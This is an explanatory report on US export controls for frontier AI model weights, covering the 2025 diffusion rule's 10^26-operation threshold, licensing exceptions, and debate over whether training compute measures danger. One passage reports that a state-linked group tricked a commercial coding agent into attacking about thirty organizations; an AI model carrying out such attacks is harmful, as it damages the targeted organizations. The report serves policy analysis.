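# Export controls on frontier AI model weights: compute thresholds and end-use catch-all clauses

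## How export controls decide what needs a license

Export controls are laws that require a sender to get a government license before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country or reach particular people. Most of them cover physical things such as machine tools and computer chips. In January 2025 the United States extended them to the weights of some AI models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. The rule determined which models were covered by the amount of computation used to train them, but the government never enforced it. In June 2026 the government used a different legal tool when it sent the AI developer Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign person could use two of its models.

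The rule and the letter are new uses of two old techniques. A list control requires a license for an item that meets a published technical description. A catch-all clause requires one because of the item's intended use or user, and it can cover items that appear on no list. Whether either technique could support an agreement among several states depends on how it works.

### The four questions

The US system for controlling exports of commercial goods is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the President to regulate exports of technologies and other items, mainly through the Department of Commerce. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR include the Commerce Control List, which identifies the particular items they restrict. This outline follows *U.S.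 Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress.

Most items the EAR cover are "dual-use", BIS's term for items with both commercial and military or proliferation applications (proliferation is the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and of missiles). An AI model that is good at finding software flaws fits the description well, since a company can use it to repair its own systems and an intruder can use it to break into them. Relatively few dual-use exports need a license, and the exporter has to work out whether a given shipment does.

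BIS's *Introduction to the Commerce Department Export Controls* lists four questions for deciding whether an export needs a license: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what they will do with it. The regulations add a fifth, which BIS (2019) phrases as "What else do they do?" It covers conduct such as financing or freight forwarding in support of a weapons project, and has mattered little for AI models so far.

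An exporter first classifies the item by comparing it with the technical descriptions on the control list. Each entry on the list has a code, the Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The January 2025 rule created ECCN 4E091 for model weights. It covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if their training had used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry goes into a residual class called EAR99.

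Once the exporter knows the item's code, it checks the destination. Every entry on the control list gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The Commerce Country Chart has a column for each reason and a row for each country, and an X where they meet means that the shipment needs a license unless a published exception applies. BIS (2020) explains that the list and the chart together define a control solely by the item's technical parameters and the country of ultimate destination, so nothing about the buyer matters at this step.

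BIS instructs companies to check the end user and the end use separately, even where the control list and country chart call for no license. Some people and organizations may not receive US exports at all, and others may receive them only under license, including items that anyone else in the same country could buy freely. Some uses are prohibited or need permission whoever the buyer is. Even a low-technology consumer product classified as EAR99 can need a license if it will support a prohibited end use. A catch-all clause controls exports based on the end user and end use, largely regardless of what the item is. It applies when the exporter knows of the user or the use, or when the government writes to say that particular transactions need a license.

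To apply a list control, a company needs to know its own product, and its records show how much computation it used to train a model. Applying a catch-all clause requires knowing the customer, and sometimes the customer's customer. However, a list can only describe what its drafters thought of, and it doesn't cover a product that falls just short of the description. A catch-all clause can still cover such a product.

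### Four ways for a file to move

"Export" has a wider meaning in the regulations than in ordinary speech. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines it as any actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. If a developer in California uploads a file of model weights to a server in Ireland, or flies there with the file on a drive, that is an export to Ireland. If the file only passes through a server in Ireland on its way to a customer in Brazil, the law treats the transaction as an export to Brazil.

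The US can keep jurisdiction over the file after it leaves the country. BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016) defines a reexport as sending an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another, as when the Irish data center later sends its copy to Brazil. BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, such as when the data center gives the copy to a second Irish company. A new use also counts as a transfer, even if the same company keeps the file on the same machine.

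The fourth kind of movement, a deemed export, happens without the file leaving California. A company makes a deemed export when it releases "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, and the export is treated as going to the country where that person most recently took citizenship or permanent residency. If weights count as technology, a developer makes a deemed export to India when it opens them to an engineer in its own office who is an Indian citizen with no later citizenship or permanent residency elsewhere. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, using "access information", such as a password or a decryption key, to cause a release of technology requires the same authorization as exporting the technology would.

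The proviso about technology matters because the definition of a deemed export excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Model weights don't fit neatly into either category. People don't write them the way programmers write source code, and learn almost nothing from reading them. Weights are useful because a computer can run a model with them, which makes them rather like object code. For the models it covered, the January 2025 rule classified weights as technology by placing them under the letter E, the control list's group for technology. When BIS removed the entry in November 2026, it also removed that classification.

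These definitions determine which events export controls can cover, but a company needs a license for one of those events only if a list entry or a catch-all clause also applies.

### Holding the weights and using the model

GAO describes weights as numerical parameters that make the results of certain operations in a model count more or less heavily. Roughly, a language model program turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many successive layers of arithmetic, and predicts the next fragment of text. It then adds that fragment and repeats the process. The program that does the arithmetic is comparatively short. Leading models differ from mediocre ones mostly in their weights, which are the expensive part to produce. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a study of other countries' dependence on American and Chinese models, estimates that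 the cost of leading-edge models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year.

Once training ends, the product of all that spending is stored in a file. Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. A second copy costs only storage and transmission, works exactly as well as the first, and leaves the first in place. Smugglers therefore need to get a model's weights out only once, whereas they have to move every chip they want to supply.

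Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with the American attempt to restrict exports of strong encryption in the 1990s. The knowledge spread through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 the government had largely dismantled the controls. They report the usual lesson that export controls work poorly on software that people can copy and share at almost no cost. The comparison fits open-weight models, which anyone may download and, with enough computing power, run without the developer. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a law firm's commentary, notes that the January 2025 rule exempted them. The comparison fits closed-weight models less well. Their developers, unlike the people who published cryptography, have commercial reasons to keep the files secret, and a thief would still need a great many chips to serve the model at scale.

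Most people who use a leading model never have access to its weights. They use it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers and receive answers. The model runs on machines that the developer owns or rents, and only the output is sent to the customer. The developer can log what a customer asks, refuse some requests, close the account, or withdraw the model altogether, as Anthropic did for all its customers in June 2026. These controls don't work on a copy of the weights that someone else already has.

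The difference was long thought to nearly settle whether export law applied. Another law firm's analysis, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing cloud computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The guidance covered renting computers rather than querying a model, but the same reasoning applies because an API customer receives an answer and no part of the model. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise report that foreign remote access to American software services had not generally counted as an export. The letter to Anthropic therefore surprised lawyers, as it was the first use of export controls against access to a running model.

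How much the difference matters for security depends on the type of harm. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had tricked its commercial coding agent into attacking roughly thirty organizations. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The attackers did not have the model's weights, so a control on the weights alone would not have applied to them. But because they were using Anthropic's service, Anthropic could detect them. If they had run a stolen copy on their own machines, Anthropic could not have seen what they were doing, and they would have been free to remove any safeguards trained into the model.

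### Chronology, January 2025 to November 2026

The January 2025 rule, which included a control on model weights, formally remained law until its repeal took effect in November 2026. Many accounts, including Woodward and Rogoyski's, say that the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, but Commerce announced that month that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The department later confirmed to GAO that the text would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it had completed a new rulemaking.

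- **January 2025:** BIS issues the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", known as the diffusion rule, effective on 13 January and published on 15 January. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives companies 120 days from publication before they must comply with most of it.
- **May 2025:** On 13 May, two days before that deadline, Commerce announces non-enforcement and a future rescission.
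- **June 2026:** On 12 June Commerce requires a license for foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shuts both models off for everyone, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recounts.
- **1 July 2026:** Anthropic begins restoring access, a day after it announced that Commerce had lifted the controls, in a post quoted in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).
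- **19 November 2026:** A new BIS rule on remote access to chips takes effect and repeals most of the diffusion rule, including ECCN 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

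## Which model weights the January 2025 rule controlled, and who could receive them

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or diffusion rule, fills 41 pages of the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and most of them concern chips. The few pages on model weights added ECCN 4E091 to the control list to describe the weights that needed a license, set out who could receive those weights without one, and extended US jurisdiction to some models trained abroad. The agency gives its reasons in the preamble, which differs in several places from the binding text that exporters would have had to follow. Commerce never enforced the rule, so the examples below are invented.

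### Why weights, and why 10^26 operations

BIS chose to control weights because they are easy to copy but take thousands of advanced chips several months to produce. An advanced model's design and supporting code are often public, or a competitor can reconstruct them, but without the weights the program's output is meaningless. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organization using a stolen copy to gain permanent access to everything the model could do.

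BIS chose training compute as the technical measure for separating the most advanced models from the rest, calling it "a reasonable proxy for the performance of an AI model." It cited research showing that, for a given model design, performance rises with training compute, and promised to consider better measures as they became available. How closely training compute tracks danger is disputed.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations. Models trained with fewer were already on servers around the world, and foreign suppliers offered them too, so BIS thought controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts agreed that the next generation, trained with 10^26 operations, would make it significantly easier to do things that threaten US security.

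The line was therefore meant for models that did not yet exist. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) put it at roughly double the training compute of the most advanced models of the day and concluded that the control would affect no existing model. Another law firm's summary, on the legal news site Mondaq (2025), attributes that belief to BIS. BIS made the more narrow statement that it knew of no open-weight model above the line, though its phrase "the next generation" does suggest that it thought the same of closed-weight models.

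### What counts as an operation

ECCN 4E091 covers the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations." Parameters are any values the model learns in training, so the entry doesn't cover the model's design or code. Coverage doesn't depend on the model's abilities, training data or size, except where size affects the number of operations.

The count of operations includes pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It also includes all later training, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer trains the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Collecting and curating the data doesn't count.

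BIS showed how to do the sum with a very simple model that has N parameters. For each item of training data, the computer first runs the model forward, which takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. It then works backward through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes another 4N. Each item therefore costs 6N operations, and training on D items costs:

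training compute = 6 × N × D

In a language model, the items are tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads and predicts. The formula is an estimate for real models, but it is accurate enough to show whether a model is above or below the threshold. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N is the number used per token.

The entry made one exception to the rule that preparing data didn't count. Developers often train a model partly on text written by another model. If more than ten percent of the training operations used unpublished text from a single model, the developer had to add the operations spent writing that text. If the weights of the model that wrote it were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training that model too.

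Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a fifth of that training uses unpublished text generated by the company's own older closed-weight model, which took 5 × 10^25 operations to train. The rule counted both models' training, so the new model's total would be at least 1.3 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold. If an open-weight model had generated the text, the company would have added only the operations used to generate it. Without this provision, a developer could have kept a model under the threshold by training it on text generated by a larger one.

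### Open-weight models and what people build on them

The entry does not control published weights. Mondaq notes that whether an open-weight model qualifies as published can depend on its license terms. Under this exemption, a developer that needed a government license to send its weights to a company in Mumbai could have posted the same file publicly without one.

BIS accepted this for the time being. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed-weight ones. Their developers had used less compute, and closed-weight developers had private methods that got more out of the same amount. BIS also judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study the models' safety and work on defenses against cyberattacks. Small companies could build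 products that the large developers lacked the expertise to build, as BIS said had happened with many of the best translation applications. Governments and independent researchers could also examine the models for dangers. BIS said the government would keep watching the risks and consider acting if they grew.

That left the question of closed-weight models that companies build from open-weight ones. A company might download an open-weight model, train it further on its own data and keep the result private. The rule allowed a certain amount of further training before the new model could fall under the entry, but published accounts differ on how much:

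- The preamble gives 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever is higher.
- Mondaq gives 10^25 operations or 10 percent, whichever is higher.
- The entry itself, as printed in the Federal Register, gives 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent, whichever is higher. Perkins Coie reports the same figures.

The printed entry takes precedence over the preamble, which explains the rule, because the entry is the text that went into the regulations. BIS also posted the rule on its website before publication and stated there that the Federal Register version would prevail if the two differed.

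The entry does not make entirely clear what the 25 percent is a percentage of. It refers to the training operations "defined in Note 2," but it has both a Technical Note 2, which defines operations, and a Note 2, which covers something else. Perkins Coie reads it as 25 percent of the model's total training operations. This fits the numbers, because 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of 10^26. On that reading, the fixed figure sets the limit for models whose total is up to 10^26, and the percentage sets it for models above that.

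### The floor set by the best open-weight model

Note 2 exempts some closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS reasoned that once anyone can download a powerful model for free, nobody has a reason to steal a weaker one. In the preamble, it therefore committed to exempting closed-weight models that are "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model."

The binding text sets a different test, which compares amounts of training compute. It first identifies the most advanced published model, using a combination of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do). It then estimates how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed-weight model is not controlled if its developer trained it with fewer operations than that. Better training methods would normally lower the estimate over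 time, but the note says that it should not decrease for that reason. The discovery of a more efficient training method would therefore not cause a model that had been freed from control to become controlled again.

The difference between the two tests matters most when open-weight models catch up through more efficient training. Suppose a new open-weight model matches the best closed-weight models, and published methods can produce an equally capable model with 6 × 10^25 operations. The floor is then below 10^26, where the entry doesn't apply anyway, so it releases no models from control. Closed-weight models trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would still need a license, even though anyone could download something just as capable. The text would then have defeated the purpose BIS gave for it.

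An exporter could classify its own model only by relying on guidance from BIS or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that evaluated AI models. Otherwise, it had to ask BIS for a classification, even if it had run its own benchmark tests.

### Four invented models

The four models below show how the entry and its notes apply together. The compute figures come from the formula above, and all four developers keep their weights private.

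| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 billion | 20 trillion | 4.8 × 10^25 | No |
| B | 1 trillion | 30 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes |
| C, built on an open-weight model | 500 billion | 30 trillion, then 5 trillion more | 9 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26 | No |
| D, which the best open-weight model now matches | 800 billion | 25 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Depends on the floor |

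Model A is below the threshold, so its developer could export the weights without a license under this entry, though the catch-all clauses and the bans on particular recipients would still apply. Model B is above the threshold, and no note exempts it.

Model C is not controlled, even though its total operations exceed the threshold, because the company added 1.5 × 10^25 operations to a published model, which is within the allowance of 2.5 × 10^25. Under the figures that Mondaq reports, it would have needed a license. If the company had added 4 × 10^25 operations, it would have exceeded both the fixed figure and the percentage, and the model would have been controlled unless the floor had risen high enough to exempt it.

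Suppose that matching the best open-weight model would take 1.5 × 10^26 operations with the most efficient published methods. Model D would not be controlled, because it took 1.2 × 10^26. If matching the open-weight model would take only 9 × 10^25 operations, Model D would stay controlled, even though it can do no more than a model that anyone can download. Model B took 1.8 × 10^26 operations, so it would stay controlled in both cases, even if it were no more capable than Model D.

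### The license requirement and the favored partners

The rule required a license to export weights covered by the entry to any country, including close allies. It also required one for reexports and for transfers within a foreign country. BIS created a single exception, License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), which allowed export without a license application if the exporter met its conditions.

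The exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or in one of 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose partners whose governments had taken measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and where companies would use advanced AI in ways that served the shared interests of the United States and its allies. The list included ten of the European Union's 27 members and left out India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland.

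Eligibility for the exception depended mainly on where the company or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. A German company could receive weights under the exception at a site in Brazil, but a Brazilian company could not use it even at an office in Berlin. The exception did not cover sites in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China and Russia. BIS wanted to let partner companies store models in most other countries because US developers might need to keep copies abroad to serve foreign customers well.

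The exception also came with security conditions. Mondaq's summary suggests that they applied only to sites outside the partner countries, but under the binding text they applied to sites inside them as well. The company had to store the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's guidelines for data centers, which would have become compulsory on 15 January 2026:

- **Buildings and systems.** The data center had to meet standards based on the US government's requirements for its own most sensitive unclassified cloud systems, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server areas could have no windows. The site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion detection system with a response time of 15 minutes.
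- **Computer security.** The company had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used, and to log how people used its systems. It also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection that led to the weights.
- **Staff.** The company had to vet anyone who could enter the data center without an escort. It was supposed to rule out people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or a country in Group D:5, and to run a program for detecting threats from its own employees.

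The limit on data leaving the system guarded against a thief copying the weights out over a network a little at a time. If a connection was fast enough to extract the full weights in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed API. Model B has a trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights take up a terabyte. Copying that much in six months requires about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. Almost any useful connection to the model would therefore have needed such an API.

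A company that did not qualify for the exception could still apply for a license. Under the binding text, BIS would review the application with a "presumption of denial" if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the United States and the 18 partners. BIS could still approve the license, but the applicant would have to persuade it to do so. BIS justified the presumption by citing the extreme consequences of a single diversion and the ease of copying weights.

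The preamble describes this policy in two other ways. One passage applies a presumption of denial to every application for weights. Another applies it only to destinations outside the partner list, with a presumption of approval for those on the list. The difference between the preamble and the binding text would matter to a Japanese company that wanted to keep weights at its site in Shanghai. The company would need a license because the exception would not cover that site. Both versions in the preamble presume denial, while the binding text sets no presumption because the company is headquartered in Japan.

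### One set of weights and four recipients

Suppose that the developer of Model B is in California and four customers ask for a copy of the weights.

The first is a Japanese company that wants to run the model at its data center near Tokyo. The shipment falls under the worldwide license requirement, but if the data center meets the security conditions, License Exception AIA lets the developer send the file without applying to BIS.

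The same company then asks for a second copy for its data center in India. The exception covers this too, because the company is headquartered in Japan, and India is not in Group D:5. The Indian site has to meet the same security conditions. Giving that copy to an Indian business partner later would be an in-country transfer, which needs its own license.

The third customer is an Indian company. It cannot use the exception, even if its data center is next door to the Japanese company's and just as secure. The developer would have to apply for a license, and BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. Moving the weights to a site in Tokyo wouldn't help, because the company's headquarters would still be in India.

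The fourth customer, a Chinese company, also cannot use the exception and faces a presumption of denial, wherever its data center is. The rule's formal policy on model weights was therefore the same for Indian and Chinese companies. In practice, BIS might have treated their applications differently, since it could weigh the risk of diversion in each case. The two countries did differ as storage locations, because a partner company could keep weights in India under the exception but not in China.

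The rule treated chips differently. Perkins Coie sorts countries into three tiers: the United States and the partners at the top, Group D:5 countries and Macau at the bottom, and everyone else in the middle. A middle-tier country such as India could get chips up to a quota with a presumption of approval, but it had no quota for weights.

### Employees and cloud customers

AI companies employ many foreign engineers, and giving one of them access to the weights would otherwise have required a license, because it counted as a deemed export. The rule lifted that requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country. An Indian citizen on the permanent staff of a California developer could therefore work with Model B's weights without a license, but an engineer visiting from an Indian company would have needed one.

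This relief did not depend on the employee's nationality, so it covered Chinese citizens on the permanent staff. It did not lift the entry's separate anti-terrorism control for Iran, Syria and North Korea.

BIS also worried about foreign companies that might train a model on rented American computers. Suppose the Indian company sets up a subsidiary in Texas, which rents chips from a US cloud provider to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. When the training ends, the provider hands the weights to the subsidiary. No export has taken place because the weights have not left the country, but the subsidiary could quickly send them to its parent.

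BIS responded with a new "red flag," its term for a published warning sign that an exporter should look more closely at a transaction. Red flag 28 applied to anyone providing computing services to train a model above the threshold for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the United States and the partner countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a license or tell the customer that it needed one. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be guilty of aiding and abetting if the customer exported the weights illegally.

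The red flag did not forbid the training. Like a catch-all clause, it depended on what the provider could learn about its customer's plans.

### Models trained outside the United States

A control on American weights would have had limited effect if a developer could train an equally powerful model abroad and sell it to anyone. BIS therefore used a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with specified US technology or equipment. Such rules usually cover manufactured goods, but the new one, section 734.9(l) of the EAR, covered models trained in foreign data centers with such technology or equipment.

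The test had two parts. The model had to meet the description in ECCN 4E091, and the facility that produced it, or a "major component" of that facility, had to be subject to the EAR and belong to certain listed categories of advanced chips and computers. BIS explained that the chips and servers in a data center would count as major components. The same document extended US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with US technology to cover shipments to any country.

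Suppose a French company trains a closed-weight model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a data center in Finland, using American-designed chips made in Taiwan. The chips are subject to the EAR, so the weights are too. Moving the weights from Finland to France is a reexport, and License Exception AIA covers it if the French facility meets the security conditions. Selling a copy to an Indian bank requires a US license, with a presumption of denial, even though neither company is American and the weights have never been in the United States. Fine-tuning the model on equipment outside US jurisdiction would not remove it from US export controls.

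BIS considered it impossible to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and found that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with US technology. On that view, the rule covered most closed-weight models above that threshold anywhere in the world. It formally covered even a Chinese developer that had trained such a model on chips subject to the EAR. It is hard to see how BIS could have enforced a license requirement on transfers of weights between Chinese companies. The rule would have been much easier to enforce against a company in France, because that company needed a continuing supply of American chips.

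### What the weights control needed from the chip quotas

BIS acknowledged that keeping weights away from a country would do little if the country could train its own models. It counted on its chip controls to prevent that. Each country that was neither a partner nor in Group D:5 would get a quota of 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) for 2025 to 2027. TPP is the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, based on its operations per second and the number of bits in each number it works with. Perkins Coie puts the quota at roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips. A country could double its quota by giving the US government certain assurances.

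A quota of that size would not by itself have kept a country below 10^26 operations. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in training, 790 million TPP comes to about 5 × 10^19 operations per second. If the country's companies had put all the chips into one cluster and run it at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, they could have reached 10^26 operations in about two months. The quota would probably have been spread among many owners, though. The quota would also have restricted a country more as leading developers moved to much larger training runs.

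BIS also used the 10^26 threshold in ECCN 4E091 to restrict what some companies could do with their chips. Companies could apply to become "validated end users," which let them receive far more chips. In return, they could not train a model above the threshold outside the United States and the partner countries without BIS's permission, nor rent out their computers for a company from elsewhere to do so. They could fine-tune such a model if the extra training was no more than 25 percent of the original training. Partner companies that received chips under License Exception AIA had to promise not to rent them to companies based or located outside the partner list for training such models.

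### Access through an API

The Indian company that could not get Model B's weights could still have used the model through the developer's API, because the rule put no new restriction on API access. The rule did not stop the Chinese company from doing the same, but other export rules or the developer's own policies might have.

BIS deliberately did not restrict API access. It sought to control where weights and large groups of chips were located, so that people around the world could keep using even the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. It expected this to preserve most of the benefits of AI at a lower risk to national security.

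BIS applied the same policy to validated data centers abroad. These centers could offer API access to AI models and rent computers to customers who wanted to run a model rather than train one. Under the guidelines, these services would become prohibited only if the government placed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States, which the rule did not do.

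## Whether training compute identifies dangerous models

A license requirement that begins at 10^26 training operations makes sense only if the models above that threshold are mostly the ones that could do serious harm. Researchers broadly agree that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, but they disagree about how precisely the number of operations measures capability and how strongly general capability is related to danger.

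### The case for counting operations

A developer knows roughly how much compute a model will take before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips and pay for them. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, note that the European Union's AI Act relies on this advance knowledge. A developer must notify the regulator within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold, even if training is still under way. Developers can test a model's capabilities only once there is a model to test. For an export control, the early warning gives the developer time to arrange secure storage or apply for a license before it has weights to export.

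A high threshold also leaves small developers alone. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate that a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $100 million. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, counts this narrow reach among the advantages of regulating by scale, since a government can watch the few companies that buy enough chips and ignore everyone else.

The technical argument comes from scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. Performance is usually measured by the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. Pistillo and Villalobos use a scaling law from a 2022 study of the Chinchilla model, in which the loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power 0.15, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 10 percent. The loss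 falls smoothly as compute increases, with no abrupt change at 10^26 operations.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capabilities and has checked how closely the two are related. When a developer discloses too little to calculate a model's training compute directly, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's benchmark scores. It tested this method on models with known compute, leaving each one out in turn and estimating its compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. DeepSeek-V2 took 10^24 operations to train but scored like a model that had taken 4.6 × 10^24.

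That is good enough to tell a leading model from a mediocre one of the same generation, but not to reliably rank two models on either side of a threshold. Epoch also left "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, out of the test because it thought the relationship might be different for them.

### The same capability for less compute

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023 to estimate how quickly this happens. It found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to fourteen months.

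The width of that interval matters a great deal for a fixed threshold. The diffusion rule was on the books for 22 months. If the past trend continued, a developer at the end of that period could match a 10^26 model from the beginning with this many operations:

| Halving time | Reduction over 22 months | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 3 times | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| 8 months | 7 times | 1.5 × 10^25 |
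| 5 months | 21 times | 4.7 × 10^24 |

Even the slowest rate puts the newer model well below the threshold. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), a critique of compute-based security policy, gives two Chinese examples of efficiency making up for weaker hardware. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek's R1 were among the best models of their time, although their developers trained them on chips that complied with US export controls.

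Defenders of the threshold can answer that the leading developers also use the better methods, and use more compute as well, so models above the threshold should still be ahead of those below it. This is a fair answer if the purpose is to keep a lead over other countries. If the purpose is to keep a particular ability away from terrorists, the size of the lead doesn't matter, because the ability takes less and less compute to achieve. A government should raise its threshold over time for the first purpose and lower it for the second. BIS gave both reasons for its rule, so it is unclear whether it should have raised or lowered the threshold.

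### Gains after pretraining and at run time

Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several leading developers had reportedly been disappointed by their latest large pretraining runs. One suggested cause was a shortage of text. He cites an estimate of around 300 trillion tokens for the world's stock, and leading models were already using about 15 trillion. Meanwhile, new reasoning models were setting benchmark records without a matching increase in pretraining. Caputo worried that laws built around pretraining would no longer fit the technology, just as progress came from elsewhere.

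Epoch AI judged that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released six months earlier, because OpenAI had put its effort into the training that follows pretraining. In its list of large models, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If both judgments are right, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025 was below the diffusion rule's threshold, and the company could have sent its weights to almost any country without a license under ECCN 4E091.

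The entry counted every stage of training, so it was less exposed to this problem than a law that counted only pretraining. Epoch also expected the dip to be temporary, because developers were expanding the later stages so quickly that these would soon need very large amounts of compute.

Training compute does not include the compute a user needs to run the model. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can make up for a roughly hundredfold reduction in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^25 operations could perform like one trained with 10^27. For mathematics and programming, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times the usual run-time compute can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction in training compute.

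A user can get better answers from a small model by using more compute on each one. The developer pays for training once, but the user pays the higher running cost for every answer and needs the chips to supply the compute. Chip controls therefore give some protection against foreign users who take this approach, but less against those who need only a few very good answers, such as a working exploit for one important piece of software.

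### Building one model from another

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher." The student gets much of the teacher's ability without repeating the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos report experiments in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute. Microsoft's Orca, which learned from the models behind ChatGPT, used about 90 percent less compute than ChatGPT, and a small model called MiniMA used 98 percent less than the model it learned from.

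The diffusion rule's provision on text from other models partly dealt with this, but it applied only when a single model's text made up more than 10 percent of the training. A developer could have stayed below that share by using several teacher models. If it had devoted 8 percent of the training to text from each of three closed-weight models, nearly a quarter of the training would have been distillation, but none of the teachers' compute would have counted toward the total.

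Distillation may also pass on some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives this as a possible reason why the Chinese model Kimi K3 did much worse on cyberattack tasks than its general reputation would suggest. If so, distilled models are less of a threat than their benchmark scores imply, but that may not last.

Fine-tuning raises a similar problem. It typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute of pretraining and changes a model's general abilities little, so Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore most of it. They set out to find the point at which fine-tuning becomes retraining under another name. Repeated training runs differ in loss by about 1 percent, so they treat a 2 percent fall as the smallest reliable improvement. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, the compute needed for it is:

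0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

A developer therefore has to add 14.4 percent to the original compute, rounded up to 15, to get a detectable improvement. The diffusion rule let companies add at least 25 percent to the largest open-weight models before the result could count as a new model. By the same formula, 25 percent more compute lowers the loss by 3.3 percent, so the rule allowed a detectable improvement. But Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a technique that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the pretraining compute.

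A developer can also enlarge a small trained model instead of training a big one from scratch, which saves an estimated 20 to 76 percent of the compute. Another option is to stop training just below the threshold. The Chinchilla formula predicts that a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations has a loss only 1.6 percent higher than one trained with 10^26, a small sacrifice if it avoids a worldwide license requirement. A company that would otherwise have used ten times the threshold would have to give up much more performance, so stopping early mostly helps developers already close to the threshold.

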